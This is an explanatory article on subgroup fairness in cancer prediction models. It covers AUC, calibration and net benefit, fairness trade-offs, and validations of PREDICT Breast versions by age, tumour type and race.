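# Subgroup fairness in cancer prediction models: prostate and breast cancer

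## How cancer prediction models work and how their accuracy is measured

A cancer prediction model is a formula or algorithm that uses information about a person to estimate the probability of an outcome, such as developing a cancer, having one now, or dying within ten years of a diagnosis. Doctors use these probabilities to decide whom to screen, biopsy and treat. Subgroup fairness concerns whether the probabilities are accurate for particular groups of patients as well as for patients overall. A model may predict the total number of deaths correctly but predict too many among women of 50 and too few among women of 80, because the two errors cancel out in the total.

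There are three main types of cancer prediction model. Some estimate the chance that a healthy person will get cancer. The Gail model does this for breast cancer, and its estimate informs decisions about how often to screen a woman and whether to offer her a preventive drug. Diagnostic models estimate the chance that a person has a serious cancer now. If a man has a raised level of PSA (prostate-specific antigen, a protein that the prostate releases into the blood), a biopsy calculator estimates his chance of having a dangerous tumour, which he and his doctor can weigh before anyone takes tissue samples. Other models estimate how long a patient will live after diagnosis. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT Breast, which estimates the chance that a woman with early breast cancer will survive five years. This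 helps her judge whether chemotherapy would add enough to justify its side effects. PREDICT Prostate is for men choosing between immediate treatment and monitoring.

### What goes into the calculation

Most of the predictors in these models describe the tumour. Grade is how abnormal its cells look under the microscope; pathologists grade breast cancers from 1 to 3 and prostate cancers from 1 to 5. Stage is how far the cancer has spread, from a small lump in one place to deposits in distant organs. Oestrogen receptor status also matters in breast cancer. Tumours whose cells carry receptors for the hormone oestrogen generally respond to drugs that block it, unlike tumours without these receptors.

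Comorbidities are a patient's illnesses other than the cancer. A man of 78 with heart failure and a slow-growing prostate cancer is more likely to die of heart failure than of the cancer. Statisticians call deaths from causes other than the cancer competing mortality. Some models predict death from the cancer and others predict death from any cause, and a model can predict one outcome well and the other badly.

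Most published models combine a starting level of risk with a weight for each predictor, as Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2016) describe in *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records*. For survival, the usual form is:

risk of death by time t = 1 − S₀(t)^exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … )

Here S₀(t) is the share of patients with every predictor x at its reference value who are still alive at time t. It is calculated from the baseline hazard, the death rate over time for these patients. Each β is the weight of one predictor. Suppose 90% of reference patients survive ten years and a high grade doubles the death rate. A high-grade patient's survival is then 0.9² = 0.81, a 19% risk of death. If reference survival is actually 85%, the same patient's risk is 28%, so the model underestimates it even though the weight for grade is correct. Recalibration corrects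 this kind of error by adjusting the baseline or the overall scale to a new population, without changing the relative weights of the predictors. Machine-learning models replace the weighted sum with a more flexible function, but they also produce a probability, which researchers can check in the same ways.

### Ranking, calibration and net benefit

Discrimination is how well a model ranks people. The usual measure is the AUC, or area under the curve, also called the c-statistic:

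AUC = P(predicted risk of i > predicted risk of j), where i has the outcome and j does not

The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. An AUC of 0.5 means the model ranks patients no better than chance, and 1 means it ranks them perfectly. For survival times, the c-index is the proportion of pairs in which the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died first, counting only pairs in which it is known who died first.

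*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) examines the ADNEX model, which estimates, before surgery, the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In an external validation, meaning a test on patients whose data were not used to build the model, ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC at 0.91, because the ranking would not change, but even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would get a predicted risk below 1%.

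Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and what happens. The simplest measure divides observed events by expected ones, where the expected number is the sum of everyone's predicted risk:

O/E = (number of people who had the outcome) / (sum of predicted risks)

ADNEX had an O/E ratio of 1.23, so the 434 cancers compare with about 353 expected. A ratio above 1 means that the model predicted too few events, and below 1 too many. (Some papers report the inverse, E/O.)

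The calibration slope measures spread. Researchers fit

ln(odds of the outcome) = a + b × ln(predicted odds)

and b is the slope. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have a true risk of 75%, and those with a predicted 10% have a true 25%, so the predictions are too extreme. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to right.

Good ranking does not make up for poor calibration. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two models of heart disease risk on two million British patients. Their AUCs were almost identical, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for a version of the Framingham score, but the Framingham score overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, while the Framingham score would select 206.

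Net benefit scores the decisions themselves. It needs a threshold t, the predicted risk at which a doctor would act:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

TP (true positives) counts people whom the model flags and who have the outcome, FP (false positives) counts people whom it flags and who do not, and n is the total number of people. The fraction t/(1 − t) is the weight given to each false positive. A doctor who operates at a 10% risk accepts nine needless operations for each necessary one, so each false positive counts as one ninth of a true positive. At that threshold ADNEX flagged 414 women with cancer and 164 without, which gives 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.44. Extensive surgery for all 894 women would score 0.43, and extensive surgery for none would score 0. The model is therefore only slightly better than operating on everyone, despite its AUC of 0.91.

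Hoessly (2026) shows in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* that a model has a higher net benefit than treating nobody exactly when the observed event rate among flagged patients is above the threshold t. It has a higher net benefit than treating everybody exactly when the rate among unflagged patients is below t. Net benefit therefore depends on calibration on each side of the threshold.

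### A perfect total made of two errors

Imagine a model that predicts deaths within ten years, and three groups of 1,000 patients each.

| Group | Predicted deaths | Observed deaths | O/E |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 200 | 200 | 1.0 |
| B | 400 | 520 | 1.3 |
| C | 300 | 180 | 0.6 |
| All | 900 | 900 | 1.0 |

The overall ratio is perfect only because the model predicted 120 too few deaths in group B and 120 too many in group C. The average patient in group C has a predicted risk of 30% and a true risk of 18%. If doctors offer a harsh treatment to patients with a predicted risk of 25% or more, that patient gets it unnecessarily. The average patient in group B is told their risk is 40% when it is actually 52%, and may turn down a worthwhile treatment.

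Riley and colleagues describe a real example involving 1.1 million British women. The Framingham score predicted 1.03 times as many heart disease cases as were observed, and QRISK2 predicted 1.01 times as many. Although these overall ratios were nearly the same, QRISK2 was accurate across age groups, while the Framingham score predicted too many cases at ages 40 to 64 and too few at 70 to 74.

Even a model that is calibrated at every level of predicted risk across a whole population can lead to worse decisions within a subgroup than treating everyone or no one in it. Hoessly constructs an example with 50 men and 50 women and a treatment threshold of 50%. The model predicts a risk of 80% for 10 men whose true risk is 40% and 40 women whose true risk is 90%. It predicts 20% for 40 men whose true risk is 10% and 10 women whose true risk is 60%. Across both sexes, the outcome occurs in exactly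 80% of the people with a predicted risk of 80% and 20% of those with a predicted risk of 20%. The overall net benefit is 0.30, compared with 0 for treating everyone or no one. Among men, however, the net benefit is −0.04, which is worse than treating none of them. Among women it is 0.64, compared with 0.68 for treating all of them.

The AUC within a group can be unaffected by such errors. For example, if group B has 500 patients with a predicted risk of 20%, of whom 26% die, and 500 with a predicted risk of 60%, of whom 78% die, the AUC within the group is 0.76. Correcting the predictions to 26% and 78% leaves the AUC at 0.76, because the ranking of the patients doesn't change.

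The AUC can also drop when a model's predictions are correct. Suppose half of 1,000 patients have a 10% risk of death, half have a 50% risk, and a model predicts each risk exactly. Its AUC is 0.74. If the risks are instead 25% and 35%, again with exact predictions, the number of deaths is still 300, but the AUC is 0.56 because patients with similar risks are harder to rank. Most subgroups are more uniform than the whole population. Patients aged 70 to 75, for example, differ little in age, the strongest predictor of death in many models. Riley and colleagues cite a study of coronary disease in which each extra five years in the standard deviation of age raised the c-statistic by about 0.05. A lower figure in a subgroup may also mean that the model's weights are wrong for its members. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* notes that the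 c-statistic is affected by both the mix of patients and incorrect weights, so a single test of the difference cannot show which is responsible.

That ambiguity affects how to read the evidence that models with good overall scores can do worse in some groups. *One Size Fits None* (Roller, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) trained models for three hospital tasks and scored each one on subgroups of its test patients. The first model predicted deaths in an American intensive care unit, with an AUC of 0.89 overall and 0.86 among Black patients. The gap was much wider on the AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve), which reflects what share of flagged patients truly have the outcome. It was 0.61 overall and 0.45 among Black patients. But the AUPRC tends to fall when the outcome is rarer, and 9% of the Black patients died, compared with 12% of all patients. The figure of 0.45 is also based on only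 24 deaths, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.63. The paper found the gap between white and Black patients statistically significant, but that test also used the AUPRC.

The age gap in their kidney transplant model is harder to dismiss. The model predicted failure of the new organ with an AUPRC of 0.72 in patients under 30 and 0.51 in those over 75, although failure was slightly more common in the older patients' records. In the third task, sorting emergency patients by urgency, the model identified 86% of the most urgent cases overall and 78% of those among children. The team's manual check found that about 30% of the urgency labels in those data were wrong. None of the three experiments measured calibration by group, so they don't show which groups' predicted risks were too high or too low.

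### Competing definitions of fairness

People who call a model fair may have any of three conditions in mind.

- Equal accuracy: a chosen score, often the AUC, is the same in every group.
- Calibration in each group: among people with a predicted risk of 30%, 30% have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. In symbols, E[Y | s, Z = z] = s for every group z, where Y is the outcome and s the predicted risk.
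- Equal error rates, or equalized odds: people who have the outcome are equally likely to be flagged in every group, and so are people who do not. In symbols, P(flagged | Y = y, Z = z) is the same for every z, both for y = 1 and for y = 0.

Equal accuracy is the weakest of these tests, because exact predictions produce unequal AUCs when one group is more uniform than another. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that even the best possible model for each group usually scores differently across groups, because the groups differ in their characteristics and in how common the outcome is. That model is calibrated in every group, but its error rates are still generally unequal.

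A risk calculator can have the same sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV) in two groups and still lead to needless biopsies more often in one of them. Suppose 1,000 younger men and 1,000 older men are considering a biopsy, and 20% of the younger men and 40% of the older men have a serious cancer. In each group, the calculator flags 80% of the men with cancer (its sensitivity), and half of the men it flags have cancer (its PPV). Among the younger men, it flags 160 of the 200 with cancer and 160 of the 800 without it, which is 20% of the healthy men. Among the older men, it flags 320 of the 400 with cancer and 320 of the 600 without it, which is 53% of the healthy men, so a healthy older man is more than twice as likely as a healthy younger man to get a needless biopsy.

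Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives the general formula, with p for the share of people who have the outcome:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different cancer prevalence (p), their false positive rates must differ. A calculator accurate enough to flag only 120 healthy older men would lower their false positive rate to 20% at the same sensitivity, but a flag would then mean a 73% chance of cancer for an older man and a 50% chance for a younger one.

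Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists had shown that its error rates differed between Black and white defendants, and its defenders had replied that it was calibrated for both groups. Both findings were correct. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a score can be calibrated in each group and also have equal group averages, both among people who have the outcome and among people who do not, only if prediction is perfect or the outcome is equally common in both groups. A similar limit applies when the conditions are met only approximately. Neither exception applies to cancer, because no model predicts perfectly and both serious tumours and deaths become more common with age.

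Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, argue that the choice of measure should follow the clinical use, and they work mainly with calibration. *Towards Fair Predictions* (2026) favours ranking for survival models that help to ration scarce care, arguing that the ranking decides who gets a place and can be entirely wrong even when calibration is perfect. This is true if calibration means only that the average predicted risk is correct. A model that is calibrated at every level of risk may rank people poorly, but it cannot rank them backwards. Most of the cancer decisions described above do not involve rationing. A woman considering chemotherapy is not competing with anyone for it and needs her own risk estimate to be right, so calibration in her group matters most to her.

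Research on fairness in medical AI has rarely considered calibration. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 272 papers and found that equalized odds and the related equal opportunity were the most popular measures of group performance. Only nine papers considered calibration. An earlier paper by largely the same team (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2023) explains part of the mismatch between fairness research and clinical prediction. Much of the technical literature treats age, sex and race as information that a fair decision should ignore, but a cancer model without age would be wrong for nearly everyone.

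### How a model comes to fail a group

The simplest cause is a missing predictor. If a model has no input for comorbidity, it predicts the same risk of death for a man with heart failure and an otherwise healthy man of the same age with the same tumour. That prediction is roughly the average of their two risks, so it is too low for the man with heart failure and too high for the other.

Predictions are also inaccurate when the baseline risk differs, even if every weight is correct. Screening, for instance, moves diagnosis earlier, so patients in a country with a screening programme live longer after diagnosis than the formula predicts. Riley and colleagues describe a breast cancer mortality model that other researchers tested in eight countries. The calibration slope expected in a new country ranged from 0.41 to 1.58. After the researchers re-estimated each country's baseline death rate without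 changing the weights, the range narrowed to 0.93 to 1.08.

Baselines also drift as treatments improve and referral habits change, so a model built on outdated data may predict deaths that no longer happen. *From bedside to bench* concludes that external validation has to be repeated as populations and care change, and that no tool is ever fully validated. Drift affects subgroups differently when a new treatment reaches only some patients, such as those with one tumour type.

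When the original data include too few patients from a group, the model's weights mostly reflect other patients. Liu and colleagues (2023) cite the Framingham Heart Study, which under-represented African Americans and whose risk predictions worked poorly for them. A model built on few patients is also more likely to overfit, meaning that it learns chance patterns and its predictions become too extreme. Poor performance in a small group is also hard to detect because the group's O/E ratio is imprecise.

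A model can also predict the wrong risks when doctors give a treatment mainly to fitter patients. Suppose that an operation has no effect, that 10% of fit men and 40% of unfit men die within ten years, and that there are 1,000 of each. Surgeons operate on 800 of the fit men and 200 of the unfit. Of the 1,000 men who have the operation, 160 die; of the 1,000 who do not, 340 die. A model that includes treatment but not fitness will predict a 16% risk with surgery and 34% without it, as if the operation more than halved the risk. Unfit men who have the operation get a predicted risk of 16% when their true risk is 40%, an O/E ratio of 2.5. Recalibrating the baseline cannot fix this, because the model already predicts the correct total of 500 deaths, so it needs to include a measure of fitness.

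## PREDICT Breast: young age, tumour type and race

Missing predictors, outdated baselines and groups with too few patients have caused errors in PREDICT Breast, an online tool that helps women and their doctors decide on drug treatment after surgery for early breast cancer. Surgery can leave behind scattered cancer cells that doctors cannot see. Hormone therapy and chemotherapy lower the chance that these cells grow into a new tumour, but many women would survive without chemotherapy. PREDICT estimates a woman's chance of being alive after 5, 10 or 15 years with and without each treatment. Gordon Wishart, Paul Pharoah and colleagues built it from English cancer registry records, and it went online in 2011.

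The doctor enters the woman's age, the size and grade of the tumour, the number of lymph nodes that contain cancer, and whether the tumour has oestrogen receptors (ER-positive) or not (ER-negative). Optional entries include HER2, a growth protein that the drug trastuzumab blocks, and Ki-67, a marker of dividing cells. Version 3 also has an entry for smoking. The tool has no entry for race or other illnesses.

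### How PREDICT calculates survival

PREDICT has one equation for deaths from breast cancer and another for deaths from other causes. Hsiao, Wishart and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of the PREDICT Breast Version 3.0 Prognostic Tool*, write the calculation this way:

S_C(t) = exp(−exp(PI + Rx) × H_C(t))

S_O(t) = exp(−exp(MI) × H_O(t))

S(t) = S_C(t) × S_O(t)

S_C(t) is the chance that breast cancer has not killed the patient by year t, S_O(t) is the chance that no other cause has, and S(t) is her chance of being alive. H_C and H_O are cumulative baseline hazards, the death rates of a reference patient added up over t years. PI, the prognostic index, adds up the weights for her age and tumour, and Rx adds the effects of her treatments. MI is the equivalent index for other causes and depends mainly on age. Multiplying S_C(t) by S_O(t) to get S(t) assumes that the two risks are independent.

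The breast cancer equation has separate weights for ER-positive and ER-negative tumours because the same feature can matter much more in one type. In 2017, Candido dos Reis, Wishart and colleagues estimated in *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostication and treatment benefit prediction model* that one step up in grade multiplies the breast cancer death rate by 2.1 in ER-positive disease and 1.3 in ER-negative disease.

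Because doctors choose who gets chemotherapy, the developers took the treatment effects from pooled randomised trials rather than from registry records. In version 3.0, hormone therapy multiplies the breast cancer death rate by 0.68, standard chemotherapy by 0.78 and radiotherapy by 0.84. Chemotherapy also multiplies the death rate from other causes by 1.2.

Suppose that, without chemotherapy, a woman's cumulative hazard over ten years is 0.20 for breast cancer and 0.05 for other causes. Her chance of being alive at ten years is exp(−0.25), or 77.9%. Chemotherapy cuts the breast cancer hazard to 0.156 and raises the hazard from other causes to 0.06, so her chance of being alive becomes exp(−0.216), or 80.6%. Her ten-year risk of dying of breast cancer falls by 3.7 percentage points, but her overall survival rises by only 2.7 points.

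Doctors at the Cambridge Breast Unit usually advise against chemotherapy if it is predicted to reduce ten-year breast cancer deaths by less than 3 percentage points, and in favour if the reduction is above 5. Between 3 and 5, as in this example, the woman's own preferences count for more. PREDICT applies the same multiplier from trials to every woman, so her predicted benefit depends almost entirely on her predicted risk. If the model underestimates a group's risk, it also underestimates their benefit from chemotherapy.

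### Version 2 and young women

The first version of PREDICT Breast used age only to predict deaths from other causes, so a woman of 30 and a woman of 60 with identical tumours had the same predicted risk of dying of breast cancer. But young women with ER-positive tumours did worse. Lundgren, Frediksson and colleagues (2026), in *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients*, cite a British evaluation of version 1.1 in women aged 40 or under. It found that the model underestimated five-year deaths by 56% in ER-positive disease and overestimated them by 21% in ER-negative disease.

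Candido dos Reis and colleagues built version 2 by refitting the model on 5,738 women from the original region, with longer follow-up. They added age to the breast cancer equations and replaced the categories for tumour size and lymph nodes with smooth curves. In ER-positive disease, the fitted risk rose at both ends of the age range, and steeply below 35. They then compared both versions' predictions with ten-year breast cancer deaths in three other groups of patients. The rows below show the results for women with ER-positive tumours.

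| Group | Women | Observed deaths | Version 1 predicted | Version 2 predicted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aged 20–29 | 140 | 34 | 24 | 48 |
| Aged 30–39 | 1,633 | 304 | 276 | 317 |
| Aged 40–49 | 1,063 | 167 | 203 | 186 |
| Tumour under 10 mm | 352 | 27 | 20 | 18 |
| Tumour 50 mm or more | 289 | 98 | 123 | 132 |
| All ER-positive | 3,875 | 633 | 643 | 677 |

Version 2 was more accurate for women in their thirties and forties. For women in their twenties, it replaced an underestimate (O/E 1.40) with an overestimate of similar size (0.71). The refit had little data for that age group, since only 12 of the women used to build it were under 30 with ER-positive tumours, and 5 of them had died of breast cancer. Predictions also became less accurate for the smallest and largest tumours, as did the predicted total for all ER-positive women.

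### Version 3 and the falling death rate

Both versions used data from women diagnosed between 1999 and 2003, and survival has improved since then. For version 3.0, released in 2024, the developers refitted the equations on 35,474 women diagnosed in eastern England from 2000 to 2017. They added year of diagnosis as a predictor, so the predicted death rate is lower for women diagnosed more recently. They also added the benefit of radiotherapy and the harms of radiotherapy and chemotherapy. The larger data set showed that, among women with ER-negative tumours, risk is higher in both the young and the old. Version 2 had modelled the effect of age in these women as a straight line.

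The developers tested version 3.0 on women from other English registries. It predicted the number of breast cancer deaths to within 10% at 5, 10 and 15 years for both oestrogen receptor-positive and receptor-negative tumours, while version 2.2 predicted too many. Version 3.0 predicted about 10% too few deaths from other causes.

The change affects many treatment decisions. To compare the two versions, the developers translated the Cambridge thresholds into ten-year risks of dying of breast cancer (up to 15% is low, 15% to 20% moderate and above 20% high). With standard chemotherapy, a 15% risk corresponds to a benefit of about 3.1 points, close to the unit's lower threshold. Among 32,408 women in the West Midlands registry, version 2.2 put 10,053 in the moderate or high group. Version 3.0 moved 3,821 of them (38%) to low risk, where doctors would usually advise against chemotherapy. If version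 3.0's predictions are accurate, these women avoid a harsh treatment that would have helped few of them, but if the predictions are too low for some group, women in that group miss a treatment worth having.

Version 3.1 then adjusted the baseline hazards for women who have surgery before any drug treatment. These are the tool's intended patients, but they are a shrinking group. In the Netherlands, the share of patients who have drugs before surgery rose from 9% in 2005 to 51% in 2023 (Vreven, Verheul and colleagues, 2025, *Comparative validation of PREDICT versions 3.1 and 2.2 for overall survival*).

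### Women under 40, with and without drug treatment

Most young women with breast cancer now receive drugs, which makes it hard to test whether PREDICT estimates their untreated risk correctly. In *External validation and clinical utility assessment of PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model*, Wang, Broeks and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by studying Dutch women from 1989 to 2000, when doctors considered cancer that had not reached the lymph nodes to be low risk and usually gave no drugs after surgery. They followed 2,264 such women aged 25 to 39, of whom 492 died within ten years.

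Version 2.2 predicted far too few deaths, with an O/E ratio of 1.33 (95% interval 1.22 to 1.43). The error varied by tumour type:

| Tumour type | Women | O/E | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ER-positive | 1,614 | 1.45 | 0.69 |
| ER-negative | 650 | 1.13 | 0.56 |
| Hormone receptor-positive, HER2-positive | 274 | 1.65 | 0.57 |
| Triple-negative | 506 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Triple-negative with an inherited BRCA1/2 mutation | 98 | 1.46 | 0.51 |

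Triple-negative tumours have no oestrogen or progesterone receptors and no excess HER2. Inherited mutations in the BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes greatly raise the risk of breast cancer. The AUC is low in ER-negative disease partly because the patients were similar. All were young and had no cancer in their lymph nodes, and 81% of those with a confirmed ER-negative tumour had grade 3 disease.

Wang and colleagues also calculated net benefit. For ER-positive tumours, they assumed that doctors would recommend chemotherapy at a ten-year risk of death of 12%. Out of every 1,000 women, PREDICT flagged 145 who died and 324 who did not, for a net benefit of 101 per 1,000, compared with 98 for treating everyone. The difference is small because 62 of the 532 women the model did not flag died, or 11.7%, just below the 12% threshold for treatment. For ER-negative tumours, with a threshold of 8%, the model flagged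 993 of every 1,000 women and did no better than treating them all.

The team suggests that the model underestimates how much young women benefit from drugs. The developers estimated the untreated death rate by taking the death rate of women who had mostly received treatment and dividing it by the assumed treatment effect. If chemotherapy multiplies a young woman's death rate by 0.6 but PREDICT assumes 0.78, the estimated untreated rate is 23% too low. One pooled analysis of trials found a larger benefit in young women, but a later one found that the benefit hardly depends on age. The small number of young women in the original data is a simpler explanation.

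Wang and colleagues doubt that the earlier period explains the error, since pathologists had reclassified the tumours by modern standards. Reclassification corrects for changes in diagnosis but not for changes in care, such as better treatment of relapses. The developers of version 3.0 found that death rates fell with each year of diagnosis after they accounted for tumour features and treatment, so the period probably explains part of the error.

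More recent patients show the opposite error. Lundgren and colleagues tested versions 2.2 and 3.0 on Swedish women aged 25 to 40, diagnosed from 2008 to 2019, and both versions predicted too many deaths. Among the 726 women with enough follow-up for a ten-year test, the integrated calibration index (the average gap between predicted and observed risk) was 9.8 percentage points for version 2.2 and 5.1 for version 3.0. Women with HER2-positive tumours had the largest error, 19.8 points under version 2.2 and 9.8 under version 3.0. For women with triple-negative tumours, the error fell only from 9.3 to 8.6 points.

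Some of the Swedish error may come from the records. In the ten-year group, 42% of the women had cancer in their lymph nodes, yet 65% had no chemotherapy on record. If the register missed some treatments, the researchers would have entered treated women into PREDICT as untreated, and it would have predicted too many deaths. Even so, no single correction for women under 40 would work for both studies, because version 2.2 predicted too few deaths among untreated women in the 1990s and too many among women who mostly had modern care.

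### Receptor type, age and stage in 101,282 Dutch women

Dutch guidelines recommend version 2.2 of PREDICT Breast, and Vreven and colleagues tested whether version 3.1 would be better. They compared the two on 101,282 women diagnosed between 2005 and 2013 whose first treatment was surgery. After ten years, 76.8% were alive. Version 2.2 predicted 75.2% (AUC 0.768) and version 3.1 predicted 78.7% (AUC 0.775). They also divided the women into 36 groups by age, stage, ER status and HER2 status. The table gives ten-year survival for the women under 50.

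| Tumour type | Stage | Women | Observed (%) | Version 2.2 (%) | Version 3.1 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ER-positive, HER2-negative | I | 6,502 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 94.0 |
| | II | 6,354 | 89.3 | 87.4 | 89.5 |
| | III | 1,748 | 73.4 | 67.1 | 73.9 |
| ER-positive, HER2-positive | I | 877 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| | II | 1,163 | 91.1 | 84.9 | 87.9 |
| | III | 424 | 79.0 | 59.9 | 69.1 |
| ER-negative, HER2-positive | I | 353 | 90.9 | 83.1 | 86.5 |
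| | II | 537 | 85.3 | 75.7 | 76.0 |
| | III | 297 | 69.0 | 47.8 | 48.5 |
| ER-negative, HER2-negative | I | 1,367 | 89.9 | 84.3 | 86.2 |
| | II | 1,830 | 80.3 | 76.7 | 75.7 |
| | III | 373 | 52.8 | 46.1 | 47.1 |

Version 3.1 was almost exact for younger women with the most common type, ER-positive and HER2-negative. Both versions were much too pessimistic about stage III HER2-positive cancer. For women under 50 with ER-negative tumours of this kind, predicted survival was about 48%, but 69% survived. Vreven and colleagues consider this error less important in practice because nearly all these women receive drugs whatever their predicted risk, though patients would still get a forecast that is much too bleak.

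They conclude that version 3.1 did better in most subgroups, and its predictions were closer to observed survival in 21 of the 36. But the subgroups differ greatly in size, and about 65% of the women were in subgroups where version 2.2 was closer. More than half the cohort, 54,478 women, were aged 50 to 75 with ER-positive, HER2-negative tumours, and version 2.2 was closer for them at every stage. At stage II, for example, 78.5% survived, while version 2.2 predicted 78.6% and version 3.1 predicted 81.7%. Version 3.1 was also further off for most women over 75, whose survival both versions usually overestimated.

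The Dutch registry did not record causes of death, so these results cannot show which of PREDICT's two equations caused the errors. Pharoah, who receives a share of PREDICT's licence fees, is an author of both this study and the American one below, although both report the tool's weaknesses.

*External validation of PREDICT Breast v3.1 for overall survival in international cohorts* covers 221,636 women in the Netherlands and 84,928 in Sweden. Version 3.1 slightly underestimated ten-year deaths in the Netherlands and was nearly exact in Sweden. The Dutch underestimate was somewhat larger in lobular cancer, a type that starts in the milk-producing glands. The calibration intercept, which would be 0 if the average prediction were right, was 0.20 for Dutch patients with lobular cancer and 0.13 for all Dutch patients.

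### Race and grade in the American registry

Hsiao and colleagues tested version 3.0 on women aged 25 to 84 in SEER, a programme that combines cancer registries across the United States. Their preprint gives three different counts of the women, with more than 860,000 in the abstract, 628,753 in the methods and 623,874 in the table of patient characteristics, which is also the sum of the four racial groups. The *Journal of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network* published a later version in 2025. Lundgren and colleagues cite the later version for a ten-year error of +2% in ER-negative disease, where the preprint has +4%, so some figures may have changed. The numbers below come from the preprint's result tables, which cover 327,873 women with ER-positive tumours and 82,450 with ER-negative tumours at ten years.

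Overall, version 3.0 predicted deaths much more accurately than version 2.2. Version 2.2 predicted 31% too many deaths in ER-positive disease and 39% too many in ER-negative disease. Version 3.0 predicted 8% too few in ER-positive disease and 4% too many in ER-negative disease. The table shows the ratio of observed to predicted deaths at ten years for each racial group.

| Group | O/E, breast cancer deaths | O/E, other deaths | O/E, all deaths | AUC, all deaths |
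| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ER-positive, White | 0.97 | 1.17 | 1.08 | 0.774 |
| ER-positive, Hispanic | 1.03 | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.755 |
| ER-positive, Asian | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.758 |
| ER-positive, Black | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 0.737 |
| ER-negative, White | 0.84 | 1.26 | 0.95 | 0.725 |
| ER-negative, Hispanic | 0.85 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 0.746 |
| ER-negative, Asian | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.725 |
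| ER-negative, Black | 0.97 | 1.67 | 1.11 | 0.742 |

The AUCs are similar and don't reflect the errors in the other columns. Among Asian women with ER-negative tumours, the model predicted 1,403 breast cancer deaths, but 956 occurred. Among Black women with ER-positive tumours, it predicted 4,912, but 6,978 occurred. In their abstract, Hsiao and colleagues name Black women with ER-negative tumours as the group that needs recalibration, but their tables and discussion show that the larger error is in ER-positive disease.

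They warn that PREDICT would underestimate the benefit of drugs for Black women with ER-positive tumours by about a third. That estimate is based on deaths from all causes, but the drugs prevent deaths from breast cancer. The model predicted 2,066 too few deaths, 822 from breast cancer and 1,244 from other causes. The shortfall in breast cancer deaths was 23%, which is still enough to change advice. For a woman with a predicted 12% risk of dying of breast cancer, standard chemotherapy would lower that risk by 2.5 points, which puts her in the Cambridge unit's low-benefit group. If her true risk is 1.3 times as high, or 15.6%, the benefit is 3.2 points and chemotherapy becomes a matter for discussion.

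Separating the causes of death also weakens the finding that the tool is accurate enough for White women. Their overall ratio in ER-negative disease is 0.95, but the tool predicted 2,062 too many breast cancer deaths and 1,270 too few deaths from other causes, and these errors partly offset each other. PREDICT would therefore overstate the benefit of chemotherapy for these women too.

Results from Asia differ from those for Asian Americans. At five years, version 3.0 predicted 30% too many deaths among Asian American women with ER-negative tumours. *Insights into the performance of PREDICT tool* reports on 5,424 women at a hospital in Wenzhou, China. For those with ER-negative disease, version 3.0's prediction of five-year survival was exactly right on average, while version 2.2's was 13.7 percentage points too low. *Validation of the postoperative prognostication tool PREDICT version 2.2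 and 3.0* found that both versions underestimated survival among 2,980 women at a cancer hospital in Tokyo, though version 3.0 did so by less. A single correction for all Asian women would therefore be wrong for some of them.

The American data also show errors by grade. In ER-positive disease, the O/E ratio for breast cancer deaths at ten years was 0.99 overall, but 1.22 for grade 1, 1.05 for grade 2 and 0.90 for grade 3. The ratios by tumour size and lymph node status stayed between 0.95 and 1.04. In ER-negative disease, the model predicted too many breast cancer deaths at nearly every level of these factors, most of all among women with clear lymph nodes (0.79). The errors for women under 36 were again in opposite directions by receptor type, with ratios of 1.19 for ER-positive tumours and 0.69 for ER-negative ones.

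### Changing only the baseline hazard

Hsiao and colleagues propose giving each population its own baseline hazard and keeping the weights unchanged. They reason that poor calibration comes mainly from the baseline and poor ranking from the weights. Since the model ranked women about equally well in every racial group, new weights would add little.

The correction is simple. Among Black women with ER-positive tumours, the model predicted that 11.6% would die of breast cancer within ten years, and 15.1% did. If every woman had the average risk, these figures would correspond to cumulative hazards of −ln(1 − 0.116) = 0.123 and −ln(1 − 0.151) = 0.164, so H_C(10) needs to be about 1.33 times as large. The model predicted that 9.3% would die of other causes, and 14.6% did, which gives a factor of about 1.6. With both changes, the model would predict roughly the right number of deaths from breast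 cancer and from other causes.

Multiplying every woman's hazard by 1.33 would not fix the errors by grade, because it raises the predictions for grade 1 and grade 3 alike. If Black women have the same pattern as the whole registry, the model would still predict too few deaths in grade 1 and too many in grade 3. A single factor would not fix the errors over time either. For Black women with ER-positive tumours, the ratio for breast cancer deaths was 1.64 at five years, 1.30 at ten and 1.10 at fifteen. These figures come from overlapping but different sets of women, yet they suggest that the baseline's shape over time should change as well as its level.

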